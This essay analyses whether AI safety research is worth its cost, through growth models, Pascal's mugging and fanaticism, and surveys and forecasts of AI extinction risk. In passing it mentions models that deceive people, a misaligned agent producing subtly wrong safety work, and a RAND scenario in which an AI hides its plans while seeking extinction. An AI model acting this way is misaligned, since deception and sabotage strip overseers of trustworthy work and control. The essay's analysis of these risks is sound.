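A company's rating of its own overall risk isn't a good measure of how productive its safety research is either. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models misbehaving from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express. But the models had also become more capable, and the rating might have risen further without the safety research, so the increase doesn't show that the research failed. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare models that differed only in the safety work done on them.

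Amodei's "gold mine" argument is that researchers now have better material to study. Models that deceive people or attack the wrong targets provide real failures to examine, which researchers lacked in 2023. That makes faster progress plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the failures they can fix or whether the fixes will work on the next model.

Companies also hope that AI will do much of the safety research itself. In Gan's model, the part of safety learning that uses computing power grows with the square root of that power. If automating the research made it grow in direct proportion instead, using all the computing power would speed up learning by a factor of 10.5 rather than 2.7, and the minimum time to meet the ceiling would fall from 17.2 months to about four and a half. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automating safety research "nebulous", and even allowing for them,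 he does not expect that anyone will know with high confidence within a year or two how to align a superintelligence.

Some hope that AI agents will speed up safety research. An experiment could test part of this by giving agents a safety problem and comparing their progress with that of human researchers. It would show how quickly the agents solve problems that people know how to score, but the risk of extinction may depend on problems with no reliable score, such as whether a model that seems honest would stay honest after gaining power. A misaligned agent could also produce work that looked good but was subtly wrong. Agents that speed up safety research would probably speed up capability research too, which would leave less time to use the safety findings.

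Gan's model suggests measuring how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models, which researchers could do now. They could apply methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next and see how much of the improvement survived. If half of the knowledge were lost over the whole period of development, Gan's main policy would need safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. Good results across several generations would be encouraging, but the methods would still be untested on the model most able to take over.

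### Promised research as a licence

A company never has to stop building if research always seems likely to solve the problem soon. This criticism underlies Westover's warning about a stamp of approval, and Mowshowitz makes it more broadly in *Being Against Handoverism*. He thinks the companies have no real plan for superintelligence beyond improving their current methods and hoping, and the only better course he knows of is not to build it.

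A promise of money or computing power is an especially weak reason to proceed, because it doesn't show what the research will achieve. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. That is a fixed amount, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. Even if a company gave safety research 20% of all its computing power, four times the usual share in Gan's model, the model predicts that safety learning would be only one and a half times as fast.

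The main reply is that a company that stops alone may not make anyone safer. The writer Scott Alexander makes this argument against people who want companies and their employees to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore expects that in many of the futures where humanity survives, companies keep building and some take alignment seriously. He argues that those futures become more dangerous if the companies and employees most worried about safety leave.

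Whether he is right depends on how rivals respond. Suppose three companies create a combined risk of 3% a month, of which the most careful one contributes 0.5 points. If it stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 2.5%. Stopping raises the total only if the risk from the other two grows by more than a fifth, for instance because they hire its less cautious engineers, win its customers or stop copying its safety practices. Their risk might also fall if they had been racing to keep up with it. Amodei has admitted that leading speeds up the field, which makes this a serious possibility for Anthropic.

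Nobody has measured these effects, and a company that wants to continue has an obvious reason to believe they favor continuing. Its rivals can make the same argument, so all of them may continue even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. 80,000 Hours reports that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

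Mowshowitz also objects to judging the matter by total risk alone. He thinks building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and that anyone who does it needs an extremely good reason. On that view, a company can't excuse its part in the danger by pointing out that others would take its place. He adds that the calculation should include the effect of people quitting the companies and raising the alarm.

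The reply is much weaker against a rule that binds every company, because then no rival could take over the work. Countries could still race, which is why Amodei and Lifland both want international coordination, though Amodei opposes a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers slowing development to halting it, because he thinks it would be a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position. The position could be worse if computing power accumulated during a pause and companies then used it all at once.

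A company that continues because of promising research could at least say what would make it stop. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but this leaves the judgement to Anthropic. The commitment would be stronger if the company named the results it expected by a certain date and let outside evaluators decide whether it had achieved them.

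## When expected value rests on very small probabilities

The illustrative estimates of Scientist AI's chance of preventing extinction ranged from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 500,000. Even the lower figure looks valuable when multiplied by 8 billion lives, but some people distrust any argument of this kind. They compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone who maximises expected value accepts a certain loss for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

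### The mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

Yudkowsky worried that improbable threats to enormous numbers of people could override everything else in an AI's calculations. One standard method of assigning probabilities gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is, halving it for each extra bit. But a short description can name a gigantic number, so making a threat's description slightly longer can increase the number of victims far more than it lowers the probability. Yudkowsky said he had no satisfactory solution.

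Bostrom (2009) used more manageable numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. He would give up one happy day for an expected gain of 100, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

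Critics say the case for AI safety research has the same form. Its supporters ask for money and careers now, can't show the work will succeed, and point to the size of the stakes when anyone doubts the odds. If larger stakes can always make up for worse odds, the quality of the evidence hardly matters.

### The chance of making a difference

The usual reply is that a 1% risk of extinction isn't tiny. People insure their houses against fire, even though the chance of one in any given year is less than 1%.

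This reply relies on the wrong probability. Imagine that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in exchange for your wallet. Paying him would be as foolish as paying Bostrom's mugger, because it would almost certainly not change the asteroid's path. An offer resembles Pascal's mugging when the probability of making a difference is tiny, however large the risk. The 1% figure only sets an upper limit on that probability, since nobody can remove more risk than there is.

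The probability falls below the limit by an amount that depends on who is deciding. The table assumes a 1% risk and uses the invented programme from the section on research that may fail. That programme costs $30 million and has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing extinction. The table also assumes that the programme employs 30 people and that everyone's contributions add up evenly.

| Who decides | What they do | Probability of making a difference | Expected lives saved among people now alive |
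|---|---|---|---|
| A society | Removes a tenth of the risk | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| A funder | Pays for the whole programme | 1 in 50,000 | 160,000 |
| A researcher | Does a thirtieth of the programme's work | 1 in 1.5 million | 5,300 |
| A donor | Gives the programme $5,000 | 1 in 300 million | 27 |

The reply that 1% isn't tiny works fairly well for a society. Governments can regulate companies, pay for research and negotiate treaties, so if the risk is substantial, they can plausibly remove a substantial part of it. A single researcher or donor needs a separate argument that their own contribution matters. Wiblin's estimate for a team of five, adjusted for a 10% chance of extinction and the size of the field today, gives each member about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of preventing extinction, which is very small but still 4 billion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger.

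Any chance of doing harm has to be subtracted from these figures. A researcher with a 1 in 1.5 million chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 2 million chance of causing it has a net chance of only 1 in 6 million.

### One-in-a-million risks in ordinary life

People often take precautions against risks of about one in a million without thinking it unreasonable. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and these failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train pilots to handle engine failures, and pilots plan for them before every take-off. Each training session or plan lowers the risk of a fatal crash by even less than one in a million. Defenders of work on extinction risk conclude that odds this small are no reason to dismiss it.

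But aviation precautions are repeated many times. Over 30 million flights, a precaution that averts one crash per 10 million flights averts three crashes on average and has a 95% chance of averting at least one. The airline industry can therefore be nearly sure that its precautions save lives, even though each pilot's precautions probably don't. A society that cuts its extinction risk from 1% to 0.9%, however, has a 99.9% chance of making no difference, and because extinction can happen only once, its researchers can't improve those odds by trying again after a catastrophe.

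The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar objection to an argument from seatbelts and helmets. It accepts that wearing them is reasonable because the habit lowers a person's overall risk, but denies that this justifies an arbitrary sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Someone who took only one-in-a-million gambles would need about 700,000 independent ones for an even chance of winning at least once.

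Even so, repetition can't be the whole justification for a precaution. Passengers on the last flight in history would still want the pilot to plan for an engine failure. Asteroid defence also addresses an event that will probably not happen in the lifetime of anyone working on it, and few people think this makes the work irrational.

Voting is a closer comparison for an individual. In an election with 50 million voters, one person might have a 1 in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote. If the better government would be worth $200 to each of 65 million people, that vote has an expected benefit to the country of $1,300. Someone who votes in 15 such elections has less than a 1 in 600,000 chance of ever deciding one. But many people vote out of duty or habit, so their voting doesn't show that they accept this reasoning.

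Voting and pre-flight checks also take very little effort, so they are good evidence that a one-in-a-million chance can justify a small effort, but weaker evidence that it can justify devoting a career to it.

### Why expected value leads to fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any sure good can be outweighed by a chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance. It follows from maximising expected value if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. A probability p of a good worth V has expected value pV, which exceeds the value v of a sure good whenever V > v/p, and with no limit on V, this condition can be met for any p above zero.

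*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) illustrates this with a donor who has $2,000. The donor can buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria, or pay for research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. It has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research goes against his intuition, but argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse.

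Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with a 99.9% chance of working, and the person accepts. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

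There are three ways to respond. On a "reckless" theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, every swap is an improvement. On a "timid" theory, one of the swaps is not an improvement, so there is some slight fall in probability that no increase in the payoff, however large, could make up for. On a third kind of theory, every swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is still not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

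Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to illustrate a problem with timidity. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Someone then changes the prize so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. That seems clearly better. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and reduces the smaller one by one life. After 1,000 changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Under a timid theory, this may be no better than the original ticket, but then at least one change that looked like an obvious improvement was not an improvement.

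One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. If the best possible outcome is worth M, a chance smaller than v/M cannot outweigh a sure good worth v. But when the world is already close to the limit, saving more lives adds almost nothing. The importance of helping people today could then depend on how many happy lives exist in distant galaxies. Wilkinson raises a similar problem about the past. Whether a donor should buy a bednet may depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which seems strange.

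Reckless theories have their own problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. A reckless player would give up any prize to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Such a person might neglect AI safety in favour of a religion that promised eternal life.

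Wilkinson replies to the charge that fanaticism is absurd by pointing out how badly people judge small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a reason to distrust the feeling that a small chance doesn't matter, but they don't show that a chance as small as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ matters.

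Since every option has serious drawbacks, one could conclude that rationality allows more than one attitude toward very small probabilities. The donor who buys bednets and the one who funds the long shot would then both be acting rationally. The dispute matters much less to a society with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, because a person can reject fanaticism and still think such odds are worth acting on.

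### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest response to Pascal's mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Bradley Monton proposes this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and the idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off makes small differences near it matter enormously. With a cut-off of one in a million, a chance just above it of saving one life would be better than a chance just below it of saving everyone. A cut-off also permits some gambles that look almost as reckless as the ones it forbids, because a chance just above it of winning a big enough prize can still outweigh any sure good.

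The rule also depends on how people divide the possibilities. Suppose a gas leak is certain to kill exactly one of a city's 10 million residents. Each resident has a 1 in 10 million chance of being the victim, so someone who considers the residents one at a time will ignore every possible death, even though one is certain. *Against the de minimis principle* warns that a cut-off can imply that we should ignore even a person's certain death.

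Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end whose combined probability is below the cut-off, except to break ties. All 10 million ways for the leak to kill one person are equally bad, so they count together as a certainty. But this version still has a sharp cut-off. Someone following it would refuse Bostrom's mugger, because his magical payoff is a very unlikely outcome, but could still be persuaded to pay the stranger with the asteroid. A hit and a miss each have a probability close to 50% whether or not anyone pays him, so the rule counts the tiny change he offers at full value.

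The same is true of AI safety research if the risk of extinction is 1%. If a researcher lowers that risk by 1 in 1.5 million, the probabilities of extinction and survival both remain far above any plausible cut-off, so a rule that ignores only unlikely outcomes gives no reason to dismiss the work.

The cut-off would block the stranger's argument only if it applied to the probability of making a difference. But then people could reject a worthwhile project simply because the work was divided among them. If 1,500 researchers each have a 1 in 1.5 million chance of preventing extinction, and their contributions add up, together they have a 1 in 1,000 chance. With a cut-off of one in a million, each researcher would decline to take part, though a government using the same rule would want to hire them all. A driver following the same rule would skip the seatbelt on every short trip and so go without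 one for life.

One remedy is to apply the cut-off to a whole policy or programme instead of to each person's part in it. That would allow the researchers to work, but someone would have to decide what counts as a single programme. The stranger could try to get past the cut-off by claiming that he was collecting wallets from a million people.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low credences, which reflect a person's uncertainty about how the world is. Engineers can estimate the chance of an engine failure from past failures they have counted, but the researcher's 1 in 1.5 million, like Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion, is a credence. A person might have better grounds for ignoring a low credence than a low objective chance.

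### Astronomical numbers of future lives

The comparison with Pascal's mugging is most convincing when the argument counts people who might live in the distant future. Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ lives over the next billion years falls to 10¹⁶ if one billion people are alive at a time instead of ten billion. Bostrom argued in 2013 from the lower figure that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (1 in 100 million) is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives, since 10¹⁶ lives divided by 100 million is 100 million lives.

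By this calculation, a $5,000 donation with a 1 in 300 million chance of preventing extinction saves, in expectation, 27 present lives and 33 million future ones. Almost all of its value comes from the future lives, and it would look worthwhile even if the estimate of its effect were a million times too high.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Dylan Balfour, describes a mugging that involves the same 10¹⁶ lives but no magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and one more £2 sale will keep its laboratory running. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if it is real, thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the sale would save everyone. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so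 buying the stranger a pint saves an expected ten lives.

The stranger then points out that the problem extends to every action, because any action might affect humanity's survival. Driving to one shop rather than another slightly changes the chance of crashing into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal hopes that such possibilities cancel out. The stranger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that with so much at stake, even the smallest difference would determine which shop Pascal should choose.

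Pascal also objects that humanity might survive the plague and die out later. He puts the chance of this happening within the billion years at 99%, so he divides the value of the pint by 100, to a tenth of a life. But people who lived before the later extinction would still count. If the 99% risk were spread evenly over the billion years, humanity would last about a fifth of that time on average, and the pint would still save about two expected lives.

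The philosopher David Thorstad has developed a much stronger version of this objection, which depends on the risk in each later century. If humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each future century, it can expect to survive for (1 − r)/r further centuries. The table shows how this changes Bostrom's figure, assuming a billion lives per century.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Further centuries humanity can expect | Expected future lives saved by a 1 in 100 million reduction now |
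|---|---|---|
| None until the Earth becomes uninhabitable | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.3 million | 63 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 |

Humanity would still face later dangers after avoiding extinction once. A risk of 1% a century leaves only about one part in 100,000 of the astronomical value. If the present century is as dangerous as later ones, removing all of its risk adds the value of a single century, however high that risk is. At 1% a century, this means a 1% chance of saving an average of 100 centuries, counting this one, and at 20%, a 20% chance of saving an average of five. People who think humanity will always be in great danger therefore can't use that danger to argue that safety work today has astronomical value.

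The expected value is astronomical again if this century is unusually dangerous and later ones will be very safe. Some people expect AI to create this pattern, because a safe superintelligence might protect humanity from all other threats. Thorstad's reply is weaker even for someone who is unsure whether this will happen. A person who gives lasting safety only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a 1% risk every century, would value Bostrom's tiny reduction at about a million future lives instead of 990. The figure would stay near 990 only if they thought the chance of lasting safety was well below 1 in 100,000.

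### If only people now alive count

Counting only people alive today limits the stakes to about 8 billion lives. An action with less than a 1 in 8 billion chance of preventing extinction then saves less than one life in expectation, and a mugger can't change that by inventing more victims. He could still promise existing people much longer lives, as Bostrom's mugger does, so a complete defence against Pascal's mugging would also need a limit on how much one person can gain.

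If only present lives are at stake, buying Balfour's pint saves 0.000008 expected lives. At the $10 million per life that US policy allows, that is worth $80, so Pascal would still buy the stranger the drink. The case for buying it fails only when he considers what else the money could do. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented one young child's death for every $3,710 it received. At that rate, donating the price of the pint would save about 0.0007 lives, more than 80 times as many as buying the drink.

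Safety research can pass the same test. To match the malaria charity, a $30 million programme would have to save about 8,000 expected lives, which means a 1 in a million chance of preventing extinction. The invented programme, at 1 in 50,000, would save 20 times as many expected lives as the charity. A programme at 1 in 500,000, the sceptic's figure for Scientist AI, would save twice as many. A person who thought the chance was 1 in 5 million should give to the malaria charity instead. Someone who wants to be reasonably sure of saving anybody should also choose the charity, because the safety programme will almost certainly save no one.

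If future people are left out of the calculation, the case for government spending holds up best, because most of the benefit that Shulman and Thornley count goes to people already alive. Bostrom's 2013 claim fails, because reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 80 expected lives, which the malaria charity could save for about $300,000.

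## Deciding when the probability of extinction cannot be trusted

Anyone who compares a safety programme with a malaria charity needs a figure for the risk of extinction, but nobody has measured that risk. The published figures are opinions collected by surveys, forecasting tournaments and journalists. They range from almost zero to almost 100%, and many are answers to different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

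The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys. In 2023 it contacted people who had published in leading AI venues, and 15% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports their answers to three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", though no participant saw more than one of the three.

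| Cause named in the question | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None given | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None given | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second answer should be no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome look more likely. A fourth question asked people to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

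The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate expected deaths. For the first question, the mean gives more than three times as many deaths as the median.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the first question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a few more of them choose 10%.

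Only 10% of the people invited to take the survey in 2024 responded, and nobody knows how the others would have answered. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that the figures are too high, since people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could make the figures too high or too low. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

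The choice of respondents matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard, and their median answer was about 50%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked it of 241 AI models. Their answer adds little independent evidence, because the models learned from what people had written.

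The wording of the question can affect estimates even more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve such estimates by having people debate them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate on other subjects (Hadshar describes the design). The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Only about a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, so most of them would have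 rejected the first premise of Bengio's argument, which most of the AI experts would have accepted. Months of debate changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. The figures are also old, because the tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel answered a different question in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Extinction should be less likely, because most catastrophes of that size would leave survivors.

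Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities of harm from AI than experts do. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters' low figure for extinction therefore doesn't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm is a far lower bar than extinction, though these probabilities sound worse than any of the medians for extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the bar as more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people worldwide), more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy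 or privacy.

### The public dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which is little more than three years rather than ten.

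Company heads have been vaguer. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which does not necessarily mean that anyone dies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports his estimate as 10% to 25% and puts Elon Musk's p(doom) at around 20%, with no time period for either figure. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

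The main figures measure different things:

| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | 10% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% or 10% (medians for slow or rapid progress) |
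| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

Hubinger's 10% estimate covers ten years, while the AI experts' 3% covers 78. His estimate is about three times theirs, but if the risk were spread evenly over each period, his yearly figure would be about 27 times theirs.

Some of these numbers may not be estimates in the usual sense. Axios says that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). If someone says 10% to mean "I don't know, but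 it worries me", multiplying it by 8 billion people makes it look far more precise than it is.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and think all three fail here.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, called a reference class. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of comparable drivers. For AI, people have proposed the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species as reference classes, but neither shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

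A tested theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to extrapolate to larger ones. There is no comparable theory for predicting how AI and its regulation will develop.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good record would be little evidence that a forecaster's extinction estimates are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that she never says less than 1%. She gives 1% even to one-in-a-million events, overstating their probability by a factor of 10,000. The two differ only on rare events, and never by more than one percentage point, so their scores are almost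 the same. If the lowest probability she will give is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under another. With a minimum of 1%, that is about 100 million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

Their criticism of the numbers seems largely right, but a government still has to judge the risk. If it values each American life at $10 million and refuses to spend $1 billion to remove a tenth of the risk, it is acting as if the risk were below about 1 in 340,000. It may be correct, but it has no better evidence for that figure than Hubinger has for his.

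Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be helpful even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The question is fair, because their test would exclude every measure that is worthwhile only when the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk, which is another probability judgement without a reference class.

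Their better argument is that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This puts a heavy burden on anyone who wants to halt AI development to justify the numbers. The argument is much weaker against public funding for research, which costs taxpayers money but doesn't restrict what anyone may do.

A probability estimate also only has to be accurate enough for the decision at hand. A doctoral researcher who commented on the blog of Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, makes this point and suggests first working out the probability at which the decision would change. The invented $30 million programme, which removes 0.2% of the risk, saves more lives than the malaria charity if the risk is above about 0.05%, so people who trust the superforecasters' 0.38% and people who trust the experts' 3% can agree to fund it.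 If the risk is below about 0.05%, the money would do more good elsewhere. Similarly, the best level of safety spending in Jones's model falls to zero when the risk is low enough.

Whether to halt AI development can also depend on whose estimate is used. In Jones's calculations, a planner offered 10% growth should refuse it if the one-time risk of extinction is above 1.9%, 4.9% or 35%, depending on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. At the 1.9% cutoff, a planner who accepts the superforecasters' figure should build AI, while one who accepts the experts' figure should stop.

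### Errors in very low estimates

Distrust of the numbers applies to reassuring ones too. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in a 2010 paper called *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

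Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a mistake adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, making the total about 10,000 times the calculated figure.

Experts do make such mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion.

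A possible error in the reasoning matters much less for an estimate of 1% than for one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the 1% estimate is wrong, and the true risk is then between 0% and 5%, the full risk is between 0.9% and 1.4%. But if a mistake would mean that the risk is 1%, someone who estimates one in a million has to be more than 99.99% sure of their reasoning. Bengio's safety theorem has the same weakness. Suppose it limited the risk to one in a million, but there was a 5% chance that a real system failed to meet its conditions, and the risk was 1% if so. The full risk would be at least 0.05%, or 500 times the theorem's limit.

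The formula doesn't provide a value for P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. A mistake in a proof that a collider is safe doesn't make the collider dangerous. Someone could use the formula to inflate any far-fetched threat by assuming a high value for P(X | not A), so people need a separate reason to think the danger is real.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, looked for such a reason in the case of AI and describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. But a combination of engineered pathogens might kill almost everyone, and a few hundred megatons of certain powerful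 greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

According to Vermeer's team, an AI would need to have human extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running without humans. Vermeer thinks this would be immensely difficult, though not impossible. His team considered only three kinds of threat, so a very low estimate based on their work would also have to allow for methods they didn't think of.

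*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise traces the steps to extinction without estimating its probability. Such studies can show where a safeguard might interrupt the sequence, though they can't settle whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that people should act against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. Its weak and strong versions have different implications for AI.

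Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Bengio's conclusion is very close to this: people should pursue promising research without waiting for a guarantee. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective still requires a rough estimate of the risk, but a cheap research programme can meet that test at most of the disputed probabilities. The weak version gives no clear advice on halting, because people disagree about whether halting is cost-effective.

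The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, is stronger because it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Under it, developers who can't prove that their systems are safe would have to stop.

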